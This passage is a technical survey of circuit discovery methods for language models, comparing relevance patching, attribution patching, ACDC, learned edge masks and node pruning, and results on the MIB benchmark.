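In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies the difference in activation by this coefficient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the components according to how much each contributed. It has a separate rule for each kind of layer, and several of the rules treat part of the computation as constant. The rule for attention heads, for example, holds the attention weights fixed. GELU, a common activation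 function, multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule for GELU treats that factor as constant, so the coefficient is the output divided by the input instead of the slope.

For the toy function at x = 1, the same rule gives a coefficient of 1/1 = 1 and the correct effect. The rule can also be wrong where the gradient is right. If the corrupted value were 0.5, the output would stay at 1, as the gradient predicts, but the rule would predict a fall of 0.5.

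The substitution worked well on real models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, no better than guessing. Relevance patching reached 0.956 with the same number of passes through the model. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The experiment scored components, so it doesn't show how well relevance patching ranks individual edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another repair, a second-order correction.

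### Two routes to the same answer

Even a perfect estimate of activation patching would miss some parts of a circuit. Consider

y = max(a, b)

where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing a with 0 leaves y at 1, because b is still on. Replacing b alone also changes nothing. A method that scores each input separately gives both a score of zero and drops both, and y falls to 0.

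Stepwise removal does better. If it tests a first, the output doesn't change, so it removes a. With a gone, removing b would reduce y from 1 to 0, so it keeps b. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but contains only one of the two routes. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead.

The result changes again if the experimenter restores signals instead of removing them. In the corrupted run, a, b and y are all 0. Restoring either a or b alone raises y to 1, so each has a score of 1, and even independent scoring keeps both.

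Restoring signals can also miss inputs that matter. If y = min(a, b), the output needs both inputs, so restoring only one of them doesn't change y. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways inputs can combine as logic gates. The table shows what happens to y with two inputs.

| Gate | Formula | Remove one input from the clean run | Restore one input in the corrupted run |
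|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(a, b) | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| OR | max(a, b) | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | Falls from 2 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

Most circuit discovery methods remove signals. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that, with this approach, gradient ranking finds AND and ADDER edges but no OR edges, while stepwise removal and learned masks find some of the OR edges. One working route through each OR gate is enough for faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, but not for completeness.

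They used EAP for gradient ranking, and EAP-IG may behave differently. For example, a slightly different OR gate computes y = min(1, a + b). When both inputs are on, the gradient for each is zero, so EAP misses both. EAP-IG instead averages gradients along a path that turns both inputs down together. The gradient for each input is 1 on the half of the path where a + b is below 1, so the exact path average gives each a score of 0.5. This may be one reason EAP-IG can find more faithful circuits without estimating single-edge effects more accurately.

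Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose running each method with both removal and restoration. Edges that appear only in the removal circuit count as AND edges, those that appear only in the restoration circuit as OR edges, and those in both as ADDER edges. To check these labels, they removed one or two edges feeding the same node in GPT-2 small and measured the change in the model's output on IOI. The results matched what the definitions predict. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

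The labels still depend on where each ranking is cut off. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the removal circuit and look like AND edges. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of edges. They also note that a network could contain other gates, such as XOR, that this comparison can't identify.

On IOI, circuits found by combining the two directions were about as faithful as removal-only circuits of the same size, while restoration-only circuits were less faithful. Cutting the combined circuit out of the model did more damage than cutting out a removal-only circuit, and the difference was largest for EAP. Chen, Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of better completeness, although Mueller and colleagues doubt that this kind of test is a good signal.

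### Agreement with known circuits

In 2023, Syed and colleagues claimed that edge attribution patching (EAP) outperforms ACDC, based on how well each method's circuits matched circuits that people had found by hand. They used three tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring) and treated those circuits as correct. They varied the size of the automatically found circuits and, at each size, measured the share of published edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. EAP had the best overall trade-off on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the best on the third.

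This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The comparison did not measure whether the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect. Conmy and colleagues had raised the same concern when they tested ACDC against such circuits. Their reference circuit for IOI had 1,041 edges, and they thought such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

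Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On Docstring, this combination matched the published circuit better than EAP alone.

Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead. They tested GPT-2 small on six tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, predicting a gendered pronoun after a profession, naming the country for a capital, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a thing's category. For each task, they built circuits from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and the measured effect of patching each edge separately. The circuits built from measured effects show how well scoring each edge separately works when there is no estimation error.

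EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on capitals. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges EAP picked came from heads with no input from the rest of the circuit. Deleting these heads left the circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty.

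EAP also missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, although the other methods all gave this edge a high score. Without it, the first MLP layer processes the corrupted word, and every later component that relies on that layer receives the wrong information.

A circuit can contain most of the correct circuit's nodes and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the published circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0% on IOI and 51% on Greater-Than. Node overlap is an especially weak comparison because it ignores how the components connect, but higher edge overlap didn't guarantee higher faithfulness either. For verb agreement at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more edges with the circuit built from measured effects than EAP-IG's did, yet it was far less faithful.

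Overlap was also a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. The circuits for capitals and categories had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for their nodes. The category circuit recovered 61% of the capital circuit's performance when run on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

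The measured effects clearly gave the best circuits on IOI, but not on categories. On IOI, their circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at 0.6. On categories, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, and neither set of circuits built from measured effects came close. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have reached that score by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The result is also consistent with the OR gate, where a method that scores each edge by its exact separate effect drops both routes.

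Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison of EAP and EAP-IG on two larger models, with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. EAP-IG was better wherever the two methods differed noticeably. Measuring the effect of every edge in those models would have taken too much compute, and they did not run ACDC in any of these experiments. Their results show that EAP's agreement with published circuits was misleading, but they do not show that stepwise removal would have done better.

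### Stepwise removal in vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues compared EAP-IG with Vi-CD, their version of ACDC for images. Vi-CD needed about a tenth as many edges for similar accuracy on each circuit's own class. Running EAP-IG with 10 steps instead of 3 made little difference.

Stepwise removal was feasible here partly because the researchers simplified the graph. They gave all the attention heads in a layer one shared input, instead of the usual separate incoming edges for each head. This cuts the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer. A model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small then has about 2,000 edges instead of 32,491. All the methods used the simplified graph, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Vi-CD still has to patch every edge at least once, which the researchers name as a practical limitation.

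The researchers also had to tune the method by setting a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of the performance with as few edges as possible. For the supervised transformer, the thresholds for 20 classes varied more than fourfold, from 0.016 to 0.072. A threshold that works for one class may therefore give a circuit that is too large or too inaccurate for another, and each new threshold requires another search.

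Redundancy may explain some of the difference in size. Stepwise removal keeps one route through an OR gate, whereas EAP-IG can give high scores to several routes that do the same job. A circuit without the duplicates is smaller at the same accuracy, but it describes the model less completely.

The variation between runs fits this explanation. Across repeated searches with different images of the same class, 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least nine runs out of ten, and the rest appeared less often. Edges from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign of real redundancy in the model, though the limited number of images could explain some of the variation.

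### Ablating single features in transcoders

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found a case where gradient scores did much better than real ablations. They studied Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B through cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained networks that stand in for a model's MLP layers. Each transcoder breaks the MLP computation into many features, and each feature can write to several later layers. A single prompt activates about 4,200 features in the Llama transcoder and 5,200 in the Gemma one.

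The researchers ranked these features in two main ways. They either ablated each feature separately and measured the effect, or used a gradient score like EAP's, which multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient wherever the feature writes. They then kept the top K features for each prompt and measured the KL divergence from the original model. The table shows this divergence on IOI, where lower is better.

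| Features kept | Llama, single ablation | Llama, gradient | Gemma, single ablation | Gemma, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Single ablation was slightly better at 50 features but hardly improved after that, because most ablations had no effect. On average, only about 255 features per prompt had a non-zero effect in Llama and 185 in Gemma, or roughly 6% and 4% of the active features. The remaining features were therefore ranked at random. Single ablation also needed more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt, whereas the gradient score needed one forward and one backward pass.

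Chen, He and Mesgarani call the ablation method "ACDC-style", but unlike ACDC, it scores every feature with all the others still in place and never tests again after a removal. In the OR example, it would drop both inputs where ACDC would keep one. The experiment is therefore evidence against independent ablation of very small components, and it doesn't contradict the results from vision transformers.

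They attribute the zero effects to redundancy between features, but that can't be the whole explanation. Complete redundancy can also make a feature's gradient zero, as in y = min(1, a + b) when a and b are both 1. Since the gradient ranking kept improving the circuit up to 800 features, the output must still respond slightly to many of them. Each feature's effect may have been too small for the ablation test to detect.

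The researchers also tried to correct for interactions between features. For features just below the cut-off, they measured whether a pair restored more of the behaviour together than the two did separately, and raised the scores when it did. This favours AND-like combinations. The correction lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma with 50 features, but made no difference with 200.

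## Learning which components to keep

Researchers can learn a mask, which is a set of switches that keep or remove each of the model's components. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust only the switches. Any component can be removed or restored until training ends, whereas ACDC makes each removal final before it tests the next edge.

### Training the switches

A switch with only two settings has no gradient, so training can't adjust it in small steps. During training, each switch therefore takes a value m between 0 and 1, and the component passes on a blend of two signals:

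signal = m × clean value + (1 − m) × replacement value

The replacement value depends on which kind of ablation the researchers use.

Many switches could settle at intermediate values, and rounding them at the end might then break the circuit. A common remedy is the hard concrete distribution. Each switch has one trainable number that controls how likely it is to be on. At every step, the program adds random noise to this number and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, 0.05 stretches to −0.04, so the switch is fully off, while 0.97 stretches to 1.064, so the switch is fully on. An alternative, the Gumbel-sigmoid, can round the noisy value to 0 or 1 when the model runs, while using the gradient of the unrounded value to adjust the switch.

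Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = output mismatch + λ × expected number of switches that are on

The mismatch is often the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit and a worse match. After training, the program rounds every switch to 0 or 1, and the researchers test the rounded circuit.

Training the switches together helps when components interact, because the gradient for each switch depends on the current settings of the others. In the previous section's example of redundant inputs, y = max(a, b), scoring the inputs separately can drop both. If a's switch is at 0.6 and b's is at 0.5, the output is 0.6, so turning up a improves the match, while turning up b changes nothing. Only the size penalty acts on b's switch, which falls to 0. If the penalty is small enough, training ends with a fully on and b off. If b had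 started higher, training would have kept b instead.

The starting point matters in real models too. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) trained masks for three tasks, using 12 random starting points for each. The circuits for a task were similar in size and faithfulness, but pairs of them typically had a Jaccard index between 0.5 and 0.7.

Masks also take more computing and tuning than gradient scores. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning takes 3,000 training steps, or about 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used 256 training runs for each combination of model and task to tune eight settings, and the early runs generally gave poor circuits.

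### From weights to edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021, which trains a mask over a model's individual weights. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that a component stays in the graph unless training removes all its weights. The components that remain also keep all their connections, so the mask doesn't show which of them exchange information. Conmy and colleagues tried a version that masks whole nodes, and it did worse than ACDC.

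Edge Pruning puts the switches on edges. Each component then needs its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals, so a single residual stream is not enough. Edge Pruning instead stores the components' outputs as a list and adds them up separately for each receiving component, which takes more memory. With edge switches alone, small circuits were hard to reach in training, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a switch for each node that could remove all of its outgoing edges at once.

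"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using separate examples for finding and testing circuits. The tasks were Greater-Than, gendered pronouns, IOI with one sentence template and IOI with 30 templates. On pronouns and single-template IOI, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods, and slightly more faithful for the smallest circuits. It was clearly more faithful on Greater-Than and 30-template IOI. On 30-template IOI, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%.

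The next table shows how the methods used extra training examples on that version of IOI. Every circuit had about 3.4% of the edges. Each cell gives the circuit's KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the time taken on one GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
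| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

Choosing between the two names at random would score 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance by this measure. Edge Pruning's time hardly grew because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. The comparison favours Edge Pruning in one respect, since its training directly minimises the divergence that the table reports, although on different examples. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues found to be more faithful than EAP.

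Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in the two compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. A circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite their similar accuracy, the circuit and the model gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts. When the prompts included three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the model. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

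A circuit can match the model's output while relying on different edges. To check for this, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every removal that changed the model's output a lot also changed the circuit's a lot. Some other edges mattered slightly in the circuit but not at all in the model, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The check covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can't detect important edges that the mask left out.

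### Setting everything else to zero

Yu and colleagues object to testing a circuit by replacing signals from the rest of the model with corrupted or average ones. Those replacements still carry information, so a circuit may appear to work only because the rest of the model contributes to the result. They report that well-known circuits perform close to chance when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

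Their method, DiscoGP, trains a circuit to work under that condition, using Gumbel-sigmoid switches on both weights and edges. Its loss has three terms. The first rewards the circuit for giving the full model's top answer, and the second penalises the circuit's size. The third is lowest when the model, with the circuit removed, gives every possible answer equal probability. This term is meant to make the circuit complete, although removing an incomplete circuit can also satisfy it.

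A circuit that works alone doesn't necessarily reproduce the model. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran DiscoGP on IOI and got a circuit with 93% accuracy but a KL divergence of 6.69, while Edge Pruning's circuit had 95% accuracy and a divergence of 0.17. The two methods use different ablations, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but DiscoGP's circuit evidently gives very different probabilities from the model's. Yu and colleagues consider this acceptable, because they want a circuit to perform one task and don't require it to match the model on irrelevant words. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues later used DiscoGP to find circuits for the same task that share few edges.

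### Switches for single neurons

Most edge methods treat an MLP layer as one component, although each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons. Giving every pair of neurons its own edge would make the graph far too large. Haider and colleagues instead put switches on nodes of several sizes, from whole attention or MLP layers to single heads and single neurons. Switching off a layer switches off everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 switches.

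The method used 6.3 GB of GPU memory, compared with 17.6 GB for DiscoGP, 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for EAP. The EAP figure is high because the researchers loaded the whole dataset as a single batch. A search took about 6 minutes. The method also ran on Llama 3.1-8B with one 40 GB GPU. The reported times for Edge Pruning and EAP are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so the speed comparison may be between runs on different hardware.

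On IOI, the node method's mask removed half of the MLP layers and 74% of all hidden MLP neurons, and the circuit still had 96% accuracy. Edge Pruning had no switches for MLP neurons, so it removed none. Edge Pruning's circuits were more faithful on IOI, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47, and on pronouns, with 0.07 against 0.34. On Greater-Than the two methods were about equally faithful, although the node method kept only 9 of the model's 144 attention heads. Finer switches therefore gave smaller circuits, but these were less faithful on two of the three tasks.

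The IOI circuit also conflicts with the one that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. It has no attention heads in layers 2, 4 and 8, so it lacks both published previous token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads. The corrupted prompts may explain part of this. If the clean and corrupted prompts both repeat a name in the same place, a switched-off head still passes on the correct position. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in a task about variable types. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues used averages over general training data instead.

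### Learning how to remove edges

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to learn a removal procedure that could be reused across behaviours. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small network that chooses what to remove next. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It gains reward for shrinking the circuit and loses reward if faithfulness drops below a target.

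Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours in GPT-2 small, four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, and then applied it unchanged to seven others. The policy's circuits had a faithfulness score, calculated from KL divergence, of 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.83 on a simple syllogism. Brief extra training on the syllogism raised the score to 0.92 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours gave larger circuits, even after more than twice as much training, so some of the procedure transfers.

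EAP-IG first selects 3,000 of the graph's roughly 32,000 edges, and the policy can only remove edges from that set. Khadka left out induction, a well-studied behaviour in which the model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges. Within the 3,000, however, the policy does more than follow the ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a top-K circuit of the same size, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

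ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of those ten behaviours. For Greater-Than, its circuit had 84 edges and the policy's had 464. Applying the policy takes about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC takes between 3,400 and 19,900. But the original training took about 600,000 runs and the extra training adds about 40,000, so the policy would have to be reused extensively before it saved any computing.

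### Circuit size depends on the model

Circuits may be large because the search is poor, or because the model spreads its computation over many components. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the second possibility by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

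They then trained masks that switched individual neurons and channels on or off for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Learned masks also gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient scores. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability.

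Part of the difference in size may come from counting edges, because a model whose weights are mostly zero has fewer edges between any group of nodes. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small language models and counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

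Removing weights after training does not have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer, and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. The pruned models were more modular, meaning that their neurons split more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. But when Zhang trained masks for 100 image classes and compared circuits that matched their models equally well, the circuits were no smaller. They contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes as in the dense model.

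The pruned circuits contained about 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation the model has already learned. The two studies also used different kinds of model and task, and nobody has tested Zhang's explanation by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

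### Circuits that the model does not use

A mask search chooses from an enormous number of subnetworks, and one of them may perform the task in a way that the full model never does. Earlier research even found masks that turn networks with random weights into working image classifiers. Haider and colleagues worry that zero and mean ablation make the search more likely to pick a subnetwork that works differently from the full model, because training can find a new solution that compensates for the unusual signals these ablations create.

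Drori tested whether a learned mask can produce a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The task was to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name, where the sensible answers were "he" and "she". A mask with about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The absurd task was harder than the sensible one, which needed about 10 nodes, but the mask still produced the behaviour.

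Another experiment used a simplified IOI task in which the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matches the first of two names. In all the training prompts, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. Drori trained 100 masks from different starting points, and 77 reached the required loss. Many of these circuits failed almost completely on prompts where both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts, so it could not have been using this shortcut.

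Some nodes also changed their role. In a circuit for question marks, one node's activation distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not in the full model. Layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size, can also make a few nodes seem more important than they are in the full model. Removing most components shrinks the total signal, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes that contribute only weakly to the right answer in the full model can produce it confidently on their own. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

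These results apply most directly to Drori's setup, which replaced removed signals with zeros because that gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Both setups trained masks to give the correct answer, whereas Edge Pruning trains them to match the model's output. Matching the output discourages circuits that correct the model's mistakes, but it wouldn't rule out the pronoun shortcut, because the model usually gives the correct answer on the training prompts. A comment on Drori's post suggests switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unwanted components during training. A circuit then couldn't depend on one particular set of removals whose effects happen to cancel out.

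The main reply to the objection is to test whether the circuit is necessary, by removing it from the full model and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Gao and colleagues found that deleting the few nodes in their circuits severely damaged performance. Khadka removed circuits for seven behaviours, and the match with the original model fell to about zero each time. These results show that the model needs something in the circuit, but a node can be necessary while doing a different job in the full model from the one it does in the circuit, as in Drori's examples. A set of components that many behaviours share would also pass the test. Khadka's control doesn't rule this out, because it checks whether random edges can perform the behaviour alone, not whether removing as many random edges would also destroy it.

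Predictions about the full model are harder to dismiss. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made those mistakes.

Zhang ran a necessity test with stronger controls, using masks trained to reproduce the model's own decisions and limiting the amplification from layer normalisation. After finding each class's circuit in the dense model, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored only the missing weights inside that circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, measured by the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or random nodes, or similar weights from outside the circuit, undid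 at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored its circuit. The model evidently relies on these circuits, but they average more than 11,000 nodes each, so the result is weak evidence for the reliability of circuits with 10 or 30 nodes.

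## Head-to-head comparisons on common tasks

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods, and each paper chose its own models, prompts and ablation. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices so that anyone can test a new method against the existing ones.

### Tasks and models

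MIB has four circuit discovery tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task, the prompt includes the colour of an object, and the model only has to pick the letter for that colour, which requires no outside knowledge. ARC consists of school science questions in the same format, split into an Easy and a Challenge set.

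The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark covers only 11 combinations of model and task, because a circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain little. GPT-2 small, for example, is tested only on IOI.

Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, because a different partner would change what the circuit has to do. Researchers search for circuits on public training prompts, and the leaderboard scores those circuits on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that never appear in the public data. Some of the test sets are small, such as the private multiple-choice set, which has only 50 questions.

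### Two areas on one graph

A method has to supply nine circuits for each combination, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges. The full model is the tenth point, where f is 1 by definition. MIB joins the points with straight lines and computes two areas:

CPR = area under f(k)

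CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits depart from the model in either direction, so 0 is best.

Suppose MIB averaged over two circuit sizes, half the model and the full model. Method A's half-sized circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9, while method B's has 1.5 because it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Method A gets a CPR of (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 and a CMD of (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. Method B gets a CPR of (1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25 and a CMD of (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The same circuit therefore makes method B better than A on CPR and worse on CMD.

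The gap can be much larger in practice. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 on the public IOI test set, so its circuits score the right name above the wrong one by a far larger margin than the model does. CMD is the relevant measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

MIB also builds different circuits for the two measures. For CPR it keeps the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD it keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, including those that hurt performance. A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other with the same set of scores.

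CPR and CMD are both areas that depend mostly on large circuits, because k, the fraction of edges in the circuit, is on a linear scale. The circuit with 50% of the edges gets 40% of the weight, and the full model gets another 25%. The four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together get 1.4%. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance at any of the nine sizes below the full model would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random circuits get.

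This makes a low CMD less impressive than it looks. A method whose circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, so a method can have a CMD of about 0.03 and still fail completely at the sizes a person might hope to understand.

### Results from the benchmark and the shared task

Arad and colleagues ran a public competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team combined existing methods in three ways. The team averaged the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method, so that training began from a plausible circuit. Finally, they averaged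 all four sets of scores.

The second version of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted activations at each layer separately, instead of blending only the input embeddings. This multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Each cell in the table shows CMD (lower is better) followed by CPR (higher is better) on the private test set.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
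|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.26 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.84 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.02 / 1.84 | 0.01 / 1.61 | 0.05 / 0.76 |
| Average of the three gradient scores | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
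| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

The published private-set scores for EAP-IG with blended inputs disagree. Mondorf and colleagues list CMDs of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, but Mueller and colleagues give those figures for blended activations, and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for blended inputs. The table uses the benchmark's own CMD figures. For CPR on multiple choice, Mueller and colleagues list 1.61 and Mondorf and colleagues list 1.15. The table uses 1.15, which is close to the public-set score of 1.16. If 1.61 is right, none of the combined methods beat EAP-IG on CPR for that task.

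The combined methods improved CPR more than CMD. The average of all four has the best or equal best CPR in every column, but on CMD it is no better overall than EAP-IG with blended activations. Starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG clearly raised CPR on GPT-2 small but hardly changed it on Qwen-2.5. The larger gain in CPR fits how Mondorf and colleagues tuned the training settings, by minimising CMD minus CPR. CPR varies over a much wider range than CMD, so it dominates that difference. These results are therefore better evidence that combining methods finds components that help with the task than that it explains the model more accurately.

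Node scores do badly on CMD partly because of how MIB counts size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so a small circuit can contain very few nodes. MIB reduces this effect by letting a circuit include single dimensions of a node's output, each of which counts as a small fraction of the node's edges. On CPR, node scores sometimes do better than other methods. For Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, they reach 1.84 on the private set, compared with 0.95 for EAP-IG.

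EAP-IG is the best method on average, but there are several exceptions on Llama-3.1. On the public set of ARC Challenge, EAP has a CMD of 0.18 (lower is better), while EAP-IG has 0.22 with blended inputs and 0.37 with blended activations. On ARC Easy, EAP and the blended-input version tie at 0.11, and the blended-activation version has 0.30. The extra gradient steps in EAP-IG don't reliably help on the largest model and the hardest questions, the part of the benchmark closest to ordinary use.

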